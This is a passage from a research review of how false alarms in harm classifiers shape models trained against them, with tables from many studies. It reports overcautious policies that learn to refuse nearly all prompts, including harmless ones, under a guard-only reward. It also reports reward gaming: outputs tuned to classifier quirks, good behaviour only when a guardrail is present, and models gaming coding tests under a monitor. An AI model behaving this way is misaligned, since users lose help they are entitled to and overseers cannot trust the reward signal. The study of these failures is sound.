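| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.08 |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged nearly everything, so a penalty based on its flags would fall almost equally on harmful and harmless outputs. The format may partly explain this, because option A always meant "flag" and a bias toward the first option would produce the same result. A version of the model with extra training in reasoning flagged only 16.5% of harmless texts.

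Hu also ran 25 combinations of model and test set with three random seeds each. The standard deviation of the error rates across seeds was usually zero and never more than 1.2 percentage points. The models always gave their most likely verdict, so they presumably misjudged the same texts each time.

On easier, everyday text, where a good classifier flags 1% or less, random variation could account for a larger share of the flags. A classifier that changes its verdict on 0.5% of texts is very consistent by most standards, but if it flags only 1% of texts, up to half its flags might be unstable.

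### Topics and technical depth

False-alarm rates can differ widely within one subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical weapons, on harmless exam questions. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of school- and college-level questions, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions written by experts.

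Both sets are about chemistry, so the topic alone cannot explain a rate 17 times as high. Sharma and colleagues suggest that telling harmless technical material from harmful material takes more expertise than the classifiers have. In support of this, larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on both sets than smaller ones that resisted attacks equally well.

The gap is smaller in ordinary use. On 5,000 random conversations with Claude, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. On 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat, they blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that Claude itself refused, about nine times the increase in the random conversations.

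Training can change how technical a policy's answers are, though not which questions it receives. Suppose plain and technical answers to the same harmless question had false-alarm rates of 1.5% and 26%, and training could change only the mix of the two. At k = 3, the share of plain answers under the best policy would be multiplied by 0.96 and the share of technical ones by 0.46, before renormalization. Technical answers would become about half as common relative to plain ones, with no reduction in harm. Sharma and colleagues compared sets of questions, not plain and technical answers to the same question, so the real gap between answers could be smaller.

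Some topic errors may come from the model a classifier is built on. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers trained from a base model (one without chat or safety training) did better than those trained from a safety-trained version. They suggest that safety training can teach a model to treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, whereas their classifier's rules cover only chemical weapons.

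Anthropic's newer classifiers flag much less. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05% on production traffic. But if every flag fell on one topic that made up 1% of traffic, that topic's flag rate would be 5%.

Topic also affects general language models when they screen online comments. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o about 78,000 harmless comments from three data sets. The 16% that contained offensive terms drew about half of the false alarms, which implies a false-alarm rate roughly five times as high as on the rest. Models also flagged comments without offensive terms, such as "Yes you are," which GPT-3.5 Turbo judged toxic.

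To look for a pattern in these cases, Wang and colleagues asked three models to imagine who had written each short comment and in what situation. The comments included up to 5,000 false alarms per model and 5,000 that the model had correctly passed. The researchers measured which topics were more prominent in the imagined scene than in the comment. By this measure, debate, conspiracy and politics stood out more for the false alarms than for the correctly passed comments, and education stood out less.

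This evidence is indirect, because a scene that a model invents on request may be unrelated to how it reached its verdict. Many of the topics also came from the false-alarm scenes, which made such a difference more likely to appear. But a more direct test gave a consistent result. When Wang and colleagues put a topic cue in front of comments, the false-alarm rate changed measurably.

GPT-4 Turbo raised fewer false alarms than the two weaker models, but its false alarms were more strongly associated with particular topics. If that holds for harm classifiers in general, a better classifier would give a policy fewer false alarms but a clearer pattern to learn from them.

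### Swearing, identity terms and dialect

Even when the prompt fixes the topic, a policy can avoid particular words, such as swear words. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audits AutoMod, the moderation tool of the live-streaming site Twitch, and concludes that it relies too heavily on swearing as a sign of hate. Most of AutoMod's false alarms came from one data set, and nearly 73% of those contained profanity. But that data set contains a lot of swearing, so part of the 73% may reflect how common profanity is in its harmless texts.

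Names of groups can also confuse harm classifiers. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services often flag neutral or descriptive sentences containing words such as "jews", "gays" or "islam". They also flag counter-speech, in which someone argues against hate, and slurs that members of a group have reclaimed. Google's and Microsoft's services had particular trouble with neutral mentions, OpenAI's with counter-speech and Amazon's with reclaimed slurs.

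A policy can often answer a question about discrimination without naming the group concerned. It could therefore receive fewer penalties by giving vaguer answers, even though every answer to the prompt has the same topic.

Earlier research summarized in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that classifiers disproportionately flag text resembling African American English, even when it doesn't explicitly mention race. One possible cause is that the dialect is scarce in the text used to train language models. Filters remove so much of it that it makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major collections.

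*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared general reward models' scores for paired texts in African American Language (the paper's term for the dialect) and White Mainstream English. The models agreed with human preferences 4% less often on average for the African American Language texts, and frequently scored them lower than the mainstream versions. These models do not score harm alone, so the results cannot be converted into a false-alarm rate. They suggest, however, that a dialect penalty could reach the policy through the helpfulness score as well as the harm flag.

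### Apologies, citations and storytelling

To measure the effect of style, researchers have to change how a text sounds without changing how harmful it is. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) did this with 11 language-model judges from five model families. The researchers collected answers to 576 prompts about misinformation, toxicity, self-harm, sexual content and child sexual abuse material. They then paired each answer with a copy that had one change: an apology at the start, a made-up citation, a closing offer of further help, or longer wording with the same meaning.

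The judges compared the two versions for safety, and the right answer was always a tie. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the judge picked the altered version minus the percentage in which it picked the original, averaged over both orders of presentation. In a second, more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant altered all of one model's answers and measured how much its win rate against another model changed.

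| Change | Near-identical pairs: lowest | Median judge | Highest | Shift in win rate between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | −49 | +48 | +97 | −8 to +15 |
| Citation | −48 | −7 | +2 | −8 to 0 |
| Closing offer | −17 | 0 | +10 | −1 to +2 |
| Longer wording | −25 | −5 | +8 | −2 to 0 |

The apology had by far the largest effect. GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the apologetic version safer, while Cohere's Command R usually rated it less safe. The apology barely affected the larger Command R Plus, which scored −2. Larger models were not always less affected, though, as GPT-4o favored apologies slightly more than GPT-4o mini did. Models that agreed more closely with human raters were not reliably more resistant to these changes either.

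Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose the apology because models often open a refusal with one. An apology therefore predicts a safe answer in the data that judges learn from, and a judge can rely on it without assessing the rest of the answer.

Comparing near-identical texts is relevant to training because, when harm is rare, the outputs in a group are also nearly always equally harmless. If the reward is a graded harm score, group normalization can then turn a small scoring bias toward apologies into full-sized advantages. With yes-or-no flags, the bias matters only when it moves an output across the threshold.

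Zhou and colleagues tested verdicts of this second kind with newer judges. They kept each reply's original text and added commentary that changed its tone but made no new claim. This changed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, four to five times as many as repetition alone would explain. For the other language-model judges, it changed at most 0.6%. The replies were all either harmful or refusals, so the effect on everyday harmless answers could differ.

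Rewriting the whole answer can have a larger effect than adding a sentence. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as formal news and as stories. Human annotators relabeled the new versions without seeing the old labels. Their labels matched the old ones at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed how harmful the answers were. The table shows the false-alarm rates of four classifiers.

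| Classifier | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 22% | 16% | 20% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 10% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 12% | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 10% | 10% | 6% |

With 50 harmless answers, each one changes the false alarm rate by two percentage points, so the smaller differences may be chance. The pattern is clearer for storytelling because missed harm changed too. For every classifier except Llama Guard, false alarms fell while missed harm rose by 10 to 24 points, much as they would with a higher threshold. Youden's J fell for all four classifiers, from 0.66 to 0.50 for the HarmBench classifier and from 0.86 to 0.82 for WildGuard.

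A policy trained against WildGuard could therefore reduce its flags by telling more stories, whether or not they were harmful. With Llama Guard, telling more stories would add flags on harmless text. A developer who switched between these guard models halfway through training might reverse the pressure for or against stories without changing the rules about harm.

### When shorter outputs really are safer

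Length is harder to interpret, because shorter outputs may really be less harmful. Refusals are usually short and rarely harmful, and longer answers have more chances to include something harmful. If each sentence had an independent 0.01% chance of being harmful, about 0.1% of ten-sentence answers would contain harm, compared with 0.4% of forty-sentence answers. A classifier would then be right to flag the longer answers four times as often.

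False alarms can increase with length for the same reason. If each harmless sentence had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering the classifier, the false-alarm rate would be 1% for ten sentences and 3.9% for forty. This increase is likely with the output classifier of Sharma and colleagues, which scores every token and stops the answer as soon as one score crosses the threshold, so each extra token is another chance for an error. Cunningham and colleagues trained one component of their newer system on scores averaged over neighboring tokens, because a single stray high score could otherwise flag a whole text.

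A correlation between length and harm score does not by itself show that the classifier is making mistakes, because longer texts may also contain more harmful content. A comparison that tests for mistakes has to vary the length while keeping the content the same.

The direction of the correlation also depends on what the reward model is meant to measure. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on human preferences for answers that were both helpful and harmless. Across 4,000 outputs, longer ones tended to score much higher. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found the same for three reward models trained on helpfulness data. They sampled eight outputs per prompt, and the correlation between length and reward within each set averaged between 0.55 and 0.72.

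Singhal and colleagues trained a fourth model only on harmlessness data, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with response length. Training a policy on it did not lengthen the outputs. They point out that short responses, such as declining to answer, are often harmless, so the negative correlation may be at least partly legitimate. It is also fairly weak, since a linear relationship of that strength would explain about 9% of the variation in scores. The model was a rough measure of harmlessness, as it picked the answer that people had preferred only 68% of the time on new examples.

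That correlation comes from outputs to the same prompt, which group normalization also compares. Short answers would therefore tend to get positive advantages, even when every answer to a prompt is harmless. If the model had learned the link from refusals to harmful requests, it could still favor short answers to ordinary questions, where they are no safer.

Experiments that hold content fixed suggest that length itself has little effect on safety judges. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reworded answers at greater length, seven of the 11 judges rated the longer version less safe, but usually only slightly. In their more realistic test, no judge's win rates changed by more than about two points. These results contradict the common belief that language-model judges favor long answers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant note that earlier studies often let the content change along with the length.

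Refusals offer another way to separate length from harm, since nearly all of them are safe. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) examines 998 refusals of 6 to 95 words from three versions of a model. The judge gave 96.3% of them its safest score. Longer refusals tended to score as slightly more harmful, with a correlation of 0.21. The version trained on fixed refusals averaged 17 words and the one trained on explanatory refusals averaged 71, but both had a mean harm score of 1.09 on a scale from 1 to 5.

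Zhang and colleagues also gave the judge a short refusal and a padded one for each prompt, and both got the safest score. But the scores were so close to the minimum that extra length could hardly have improved them. The test rules out a large penalty for wordy refusals, but it doesn't show how the judge would score long and short answers to harmless questions.

Length biases persist in recent reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including one that led a public ranking. Each test used a school mathematics problem with a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length, and a wordier version of the correct one. These averaged 171, 184 and 477 words, respectively. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the wordy correct solution to the incorrect one as often as it prefers the concise correct solution.

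All five models had a statistically significant bias. The oldest usually preferred the correct solution to an incorrect one when the correct one was wordy, but did no better than chance when the two were of similar length. Several newer models instead chose the incorrect solution more often when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

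These models score general quality, so their biases may not carry over to harm classifiers. But length bias can reverse direction between generations of models that serve the same purpose, so it is risky to assume that a new harm classifier favors short answers because an older one did. A developer can check by having a model expand a few hundred harmless answers without adding content, then comparing the false-alarm rates of the original and expanded answers.

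## What have models learned when optimized against harm classifiers?

The wording, tone and dialect of a harmless text all affect whether a harm classifier flags it, so a model optimized against the classifier could learn to avoid some harmless text. In the clearest case, researchers used a toxicity classifier to clean a model's training data. People judged the model's outputs less toxic, but it got worse at predicting text by and about minorities. Reinforcement learning against a guard model has produced a policy that refuses almost everything, though even a perfect classifier could have that effect when nothing rewards helpful answers. Most of these experiments used prompts that researchers picked to elicit harm, so they are weak evidence about runs in which most flags are false alarms.

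### Filtering and steering with a toxicity classifier

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, made a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic without reinforcement learning. They filtered its training data with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier built for online comments. They also filtered its outputs, drawing up to four samples and keeping the first that a different classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. They also steered the model's internal activations toward text with low predicted toxicity.

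Combining all three methods almost eliminated high toxicity scores. The original model generated 25 continuations of each prompt, and for 44% of the non-toxic prompts, at least one continuation scored above 0.5. With the three methods combined, this fell to 1%.

Human raters also found the outputs less toxic, so the methods did more than lower the classifier's scores. But the raters increasingly disagreed with the high scores that remained. After strong intervention, most outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false alarms. This alone is not evidence that a model has fitted to false alarms, because false alarms make up a larger share of flags whenever harm becomes rarer.

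The false alarms had a pattern. For their most strictly filtered model, Welbl and colleagues removed every training document that scored above 0.05. When this model continued the test prompts, 30.2% of its outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". This is evidence that the classifier was biased, but not that the model learned to avoid what the classifier flags, since such a model would have stopped writing these outputs.

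Better evidence comes from the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Strict filtering raised the loss by 34% on web documents that Perspective rated most likely to be toxic, and by 7% on those it rated least likely. Some of the increase on the first group is desirable, but the loss also rose unevenly on text that is rarely toxic. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the original model's loss was nearly the same for women and men (3.414 and 3.412), and filtering raised it more for women. Filtering also raised the loss more for sentences about ethnic minorities than for those about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than for those in white-aligned English.

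The strict filter removed 78% of the documents, although only 0.6% of the collection had a score of 0.5 or higher. Perspective's scores are meant to estimate the probability that a text is toxic, so by its estimate more than 99% of the removed documents were more likely harmless than toxic. A model trained on few documents of some kind will predict them badly, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning would learn that such text lowers its reward. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier's biases can pass into a model through filtered training data, but not that reinforcement learning has the same effect.

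A harmless topic can also nearly disappear from a model's output with only a small change in loss, just as it can with a low KL divergence. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, it raises the loss on a text of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n per token. For example, a filter could block each text about female actors 99% of the time and still raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.046 per token.

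Automatic scores were misleading about dialect too. When prompted with tweets in African American English, the filtered model wrote at least one continuation with a high toxicity score for 22% of prompts, compared with 14% for white-aligned English. Human raters found no clear difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average toxicity rating was 0.02 (standard error 0.03) for African American English and 0.04 (standard error 0.04) for white-aligned English. A developer who kept training until the gap in automatic scores closed could be removing harmless text.

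### Reinforcement learning on a harmlessness score

In an early reinforcement-learning run, Singhal and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization) to train a policy on the scores of their harmlessness model, which agreed with human preferences 68% of the time. PPO is an older algorithm that estimates the baseline with a separate network instead of a group of outputs. The outputs did not get longer, but they eventually "started to look strange". Singhal and colleagues conclude that harmlessness has its own shallow features and that developers should not optimize it alone.

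They give no harm rate and don't describe the strange outputs, so readers can't tell whether the policy had fitted to false alarms or something else. They also don't report whether the outputs got shorter, which the model's mild preference for short answers might have caused.

Their main experiments, on helpfulness, show more clearly how a policy can follow a surface feature. On one set of questions, PPO increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, 98% of the gain in reward disappeared. When they tripled the weight of the KL penalty, answers grew only to 120 tokens and the reward gain fell by three-quarters, but about 85% of this smaller gain still came from length. This roughly matches the formula for the best policy, in which a stronger KL penalty makes the policy move less, but in the same direction.

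### Training on a guard model's verdict alone

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a more detailed experiment. The Qwen team used a 4-billion-parameter version of the guard model to train Qwen3-4B, which can answer at once or write out its thinking first. In the simplest version, the reward was 1 if the guard labeled both the thinking and the final answer "safe", and 0 otherwise, including when it labeled the answer "controversial".

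All the training prompts came from the harmful part of WildJailbreak, a collection of direct and disguised harmful requests. The team sampled eight responses to each prompt and dropped any prompt whose responses were all safe or all unsafe. This left 13,700 examples for the thinking mode and 6,700 for the other.

The team graded the policy with WildGuard, a guard model, and Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model, to avoid using the classifier the policy had trained against. The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. The table shows the results without thinking, along with the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general answer quality.

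| Training | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Guard verdict only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Hybrid reward | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

The policy trained on the guard's verdict alone became almost perfectly safe by refusing almost everything. It refused 96.6% of the 2,210 test prompts. Many of those refusals were appropriate, since 2,000 of the prompts were harmful. But even if the policy refused every harmful prompt, it also refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones, or 64%.

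Ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the over-refusal. When the model answered without thinking, its scores on mathematics, coding and science questions changed by less than one point, and its Arena-Hard win rate fell by only one point. The over-refusal was probably limited to prompts that resembled the training data.

### Why a perfect classifier also favors refusal

False alarms can cause over-refusal, as in the earlier medical example, but refusals can also increase when the classifier makes no mistakes.

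Suppose the reference policy answers a harmful request harmfully 90% of the time, refuses 5% of the time, and gives a safe, useful reply (such as advice on getting help) the other 5%. A perfect classifier flags only the harmful answers. At k = 3, the best policy refuses 35% of the time, and as k grows the refusal rate approaches 50%. The share of useful replies grows by the same factor, because the reward does not distinguish them from refusals. For the same reason, the reward would not stop the network from learning only refusals if those are easier to learn.

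On a harmless prompt, a perfect classifier flags nothing, so the formula predicts no change. A real network might still refuse more often, because what it learns on harmful prompts spreads to similar harmless ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces over-refusal to this spread. During pretraining, a model learns to represent prompts that merely seem toxic much like those that really are, so learning to refuse one kind also affects the other. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) attributes over-refusal to the inability of safety-trained reasoning models to consider a harmful line of thought and then return to a safe answer. Neither explanation requires wrong labels.

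At least part of the Qwen result must come from behavior learned on harmful prompts spreading to harmless ones. Training included no prompts from the harmless categories, so the guard had little or no chance to falsely flag answers to ordinary questions. It could still have falsely flagged safe answers to harmful prompts, which would have encouraged refusal overall.

The size of the increase in refusals suggests that training did more than remove unsafe outputs. WildGuard classified 64.7% of the original outputs as safe, and 12.9% were refusals, so at least 51.8% were safe without being refusals. If training had only removed the unsafe outputs and redistributed their probability proportionally among the safe outputs for the same prompt, the refusal rate could not have exceeded 48.2%. It reached 96.6%, so refusals must also have replaced many answers that WildGuard classified as safe.

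False alarms could have caused this. The training guard was stricter than WildGuard in at least one respect, because "controversial" answers received no reward, and it may have rejected many answers that WildGuard passed. Generalization could also have caused it, if the network learned a broad tendency to refuse instead of a separate response to each prompt. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how often the training guard flagged safe answers, which the Qwen team doesn't report. Over-refusal alone therefore doesn't prove that a policy has fitted to noise.

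### What a reward for helpfulness changes

The Qwen team's hybrid reward reduces the incentive to refuse. A separate reward model scores the final answer for helpfulness. If the guard labels the thinking or the answer "unsafe", the reward is that score or −10, whichever is lower. If the guard labels the answer a refusal, the reward is the score or −5, whichever is lower. Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

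The hybrid reward changes how much a false alarm matters. Suppose a harmless answer has a helpfulness score of 0 and a probability q of being flagged. Under the hybrid reward, it averages −10q, compared with −5 for a refusal, so refusing scores higher only if the guard would flag the answer more than half the time. Under the guard-only reward, the answer averages 1 − q and an unflagged refusal gets 1, so refusing scores higher at any false-alarm rate above zero. A false-alarm rate of 1%, or even 26%, would favor refusal under the guard-only reward but not under the hybrid one.

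The results match this calculation. The hybrid policy refused only 5.3% of the test prompts, fewer than before training, and WildGuard rated 98.1% of its responses safe. Most of these prompts were harmful, so the policy must have learned to respond to many of them without refusing, in ways that WildGuard rated safe. With thinking, it refused 6.2% of prompts and WildGuard rated 97.4% of its responses safe.

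Qwen3-235B rated fewer responses safe, 86.5% in the mode without thinking and 83.4% in the mode with it. The two judges had also disagreed before training. In the mode without thinking, WildGuard originally passed at least a third of the responses that Qwen3-235B considered unsafe. After hybrid training, it passed at least 86% of such responses.

That change has at least two possible explanations. Training against one guard model may have removed the harm that guard models detect and left the harm they miss. Or Qwen3-235B may have been raising false alarms, which would make up a larger share of its flags once real harm was rare. Human labels on a few hundred of the disputed responses could settle this, but the team reports none. The formula could also explain part of the gap, because it penalizes "unsafe" responses and leaves out "controversial" ones.

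The low refusal rate and the slightly higher Arena-Hard win rate suggest that the hybrid policy lost little general usefulness. They don't rule out narrower losses, such as vaguer answers about drug doses or the disappearance of a harmless style, which could occur without changing either number much.

### Do outputs gather near the threshold?

A policy could avoid flags without refusing by writing outputs that score just below the threshold. Ball and Haupt (2025) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that ordinary safety training often has this effect, and that it is especially damaging when the classifier also serves as a filter that replaces flagged outputs with refusals.

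Their argument rests on a simple model of such a system, in which the classifier estimates the probability t that an output is harmful and the filter blocks the output if t reaches a threshold τ. An output that gets through has value u − t, its usefulness minus the expected harm. A blocked output has value −c(1 − t), where c is the user's loss when the filter blocks something harmless. If all outputs are equally useful, the value falls as t rises toward τ, then rises back toward zero as t increases beyond τ.

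With τ = 0.5, u = 1 and c = 1, a certainly safe output is worth 1, an output just below the threshold is worth 0.5, one at the threshold is worth −0.5, and a certainly harmful one is worth 0 because the filter reliably blocks it. Outputs near the threshold therefore cause the most trouble, because the classifier is least certain there.

This shows that having outputs near the threshold is bad, but not that training moves them there. Ball and Haupt did not measure where scores fell before and after ordinary training. The formula for the best policy gives their claim only limited support, because a yes-or-no penalty leaves the relative probabilities of all unflagged outputs unchanged. Outputs just below the threshold therefore gain no more than the rest. They would gain more if riskier answers also earned higher helpfulness scores, or if the network learned to make small edits that bring a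 flagged answer's score just below the threshold.

To keep outputs away from the threshold, Ball and Haupt propose a reward called Boundary Guidance, which is u − t when t is below 0.5 and u + t otherwise. They describe this as their model's formula "up to constants", but omitting the constant gives an output that the classifier is certain is harmful one point more than an equally useful output that it is certain is safe. In a second version, which uses only the classifier's score, the reward is −t below 0.5 and −(1 − t) above it, so these two outputs earn the same reward.

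They trained four models using GRPO with a KL penalty and scores from Llama Guard 2. The 7,880 prompts were 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into ignoring its safety training), 880 harmful questions and 3,000 ordinary instructions. GPT-4.1 then rated the output of the whole system, including the filter, for helpfulness from 1 to 4 and harmfulness from 0 to 3.

| Model | Helpfulness: before | Boundary Guidance | Guard only | Harmfulness: before | Boundary Guidance | Guard only |
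|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 1.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Boundary Guidance reduced harmfulness in all four models and barely changed helpfulness in the larger three. However, Ball and Haupt compared the trained models only with the untrained ones, not with models trained using an ordinary safety penalty, so we can't tell whether avoiding the threshold contributed anything. They also don't report how many false alarms the filter raised before and after training, even though their argument is about that number.

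In the guard-only runs, the smallest model came to refuse nearly everything, as Qwen3-4B had, but the three larger models stayed as helpful as before. Leaving out a reward for helpfulness therefore doesn't always lead to mass refusal. Model size might matter, as might the ordinary instructions in the training mix or a reward that treated certain harm as no worse than certain safety.

In another variant, Ball and Haupt rewarded answers to prompts that the guard classified as harmful for being more obviously unsafe, expecting the filter to catch them. The filter missed too much of the additional harm for this to work. For the largest model, it blocked 305 of 1,000 test responses, up from 33, but the harmfulness of the responses that got through rose from 0.14 to 0.27. Helpfulness fell in all four models.

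### When the reward improves but the behavior doesn't

A rising reward is weak evidence that a policy has learned the intended behavior. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares three ways to restore safety in a model that had lost some of it. The GRPO run had the highest average reward in training (0.855, against 0.793 and 0.784 for the other two) but the smallest improvement on new prompts.

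This could have happened without classifier error. The model had a safety guardrail in its context during training but not in the final test, so GRPO may have taught it to behave well only when the guardrail was present. GRPO also trained on 1,000 prompts and the other methods on 30, so their training rewards are not strictly comparable.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an October 2026 Google safety report that describes a small training run in which a penalty changed what a model wrote more than what it did.

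Inaccurate penalties can also damage the skill a developer is trying to teach. In coding experiments where a model was penalized whenever a monitor flagged it for gaming the tests, coding performance fell more when the monitor was less accurate. False alarms may have contributed by discouraging honest solutions. But a monitor's accuracy depends on both false alarms and missed cases, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the loss came from each.

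Counts of false alarms before and after training would be more direct evidence. *RePolicy* (2026) reports such counts, but for a guard model that was itself being trained. Reinforcement learning reduced its false alarms from 7.4% to 3.0% of all validation cases, and its missed harms from 8.4% to 6.8%. So reinforcement learning can make a classifier more accurate when the labels are good. Singhal and colleagues, the Qwen team, and Ball and Haupt trained policies against classifiers, but none of them reported similar counts for the classifier that supplied the reward.

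### How rare was harm in these experiments?

Harm was common in most of them. The table shows the best available indication for each, measured before training or early in it.

| Experiment | Prompts | Unsafe or flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen team | Mostly harmful requests | 35% or 53%, depending on the judge |
| *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* | Safety prompts, without the guardrail | 16% to 21% |
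| Ball and Haupt | Two-thirds jailbreaks or harmful questions | 3% to 18%, depending on the model |
| Welbl and colleagues | None (free-running text) | About 0.7% |

The last figure is an estimate. When the original model generated text without a prompt, 16% of sets of 25 samples contained at least one sample that scored above 0.5. This would happen if about 0.7% of samples scored that high.

At a harm rate of 35%, the example classifier has a precision of 98%, so almost all the flags a policy received early in training would be correct. An experiment like the Qwen team's could therefore look successful without showing how the same guard would affect a policy that was already 99.9% harmless.

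Tests of the classifiers themselves have the same limitation as the F1 scores discussed earlier. For example, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) evaluates a guard model on WildJailbreak prompts, where 99.03% of its flags are correct even though it flags 9.05% of the harmless prompts.

The experiment by Welbl and colleagues comes closest to a setting where harm is rare and shows the clearest damage to harmless text, but it used filtering and steering instead of rewards. Reinforcement learning could do less damage than discarding 78% of the training data, because a policy keeps what it learned in pretraining and a KL penalty can hold it near its starting point. It could also do more damage, because training searches for outputs that avoid flags.

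Dropping prompts whose responses all receive the same verdict is a routine choice that would matter more if harm were rare. When the Qwen team did this, most of the remaining groups of responses probably contained real harm, because the prompts were harmful and the model often complied. On everyday prompts, the same rule would mostly keep groups in which every flag is a false alarm, as in the earlier calculation for groups of eight.

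## How can one tell harm avoidance from false-alarm avoidance?

In the running example, 999 of every 1,089 flags are false alarms. If a policy stopped causing false alarms and changed nothing else, its flag rate would fall by 92%, but it would write as many harmful outputs as before. If it instead stopped writing the harmful outputs that the classifier detects, its flag rate would fall by only 8%. So we can't tell from a falling flag rate which of the two a policy has learned, and a policy whose flag rate falls more may have reduced harm less.

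Human labels on the flagged outputs would show which kind the policy had learned to avoid. Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are actually harmful, would rise to 100% if only the false alarms had disappeared and drop to zero if only the real harm had. These labels would not show whether the policy had started writing harm that the classifier misses, so people also have to label unflagged outputs.

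### What it costs to measure harm directly

The simplest method is to label a random sample of outputs from each model and compare the harm rates p₁ and p₂. The number of labels needed per model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 47,000 correctly labeled outputs per model. Those samples would contain about 47 and 24 harmful outputs, which is barely enough to rule out chance. At one minute per label, the comparison would take nearly 1,600 hours of work.

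Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 labels per model, but detecting a fall from 0.01% to 0.005% takes about 470,000. The formula also assumes independent outputs, but several outputs to the same prompt tend to be harmful or harmless together, so they provide less information than the same number of outputs to different prompts.

A sample with no harmful outputs does not rule out a low harm rate. If none of n outputs is harmful, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/n. A sample of 3,000 harmless outputs is therefore compatible with a harm rate of 0.1%, so the policy may not have improved.

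### Labeling where harm is likely

Generating and classifying outputs costs little compared with human labeling, so a developer can generate many outputs and choose which ones people label. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the outputs into groups, has people label a random sample from each group, and weights each group's harm rate by the group's share of all outputs.

Social media companies use similar methods to estimate how much harmful content their users see. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that is more likely to sample posts with many views and high risk scores. The system then corrects its estimate for each post's chance of selection. With the same number of labels, adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample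 by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. Welbl and colleagues also oversampled high-scoring outputs for their human raters.

Evaluators can also use the classifier that supplied the reward to select items for people to label, even if the policy has learned to exploit it. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that a poor classifier makes stratified sampling less efficient but can't bias the estimates, because people make the final judgment. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores less informative in a simulation, the confidence intervals widened by up to 63% but the estimates stayed accurate.

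Suppose the policy in the running example writes 100,000 outputs, and people label all the flagged ones and 3,000 of the others. The most likely result is this:

| Group | Outputs | Labeled | Found harmful | Estimated harmful outputs in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,089 | 1,089 | 90 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 98,911 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 (upper limit 99) |

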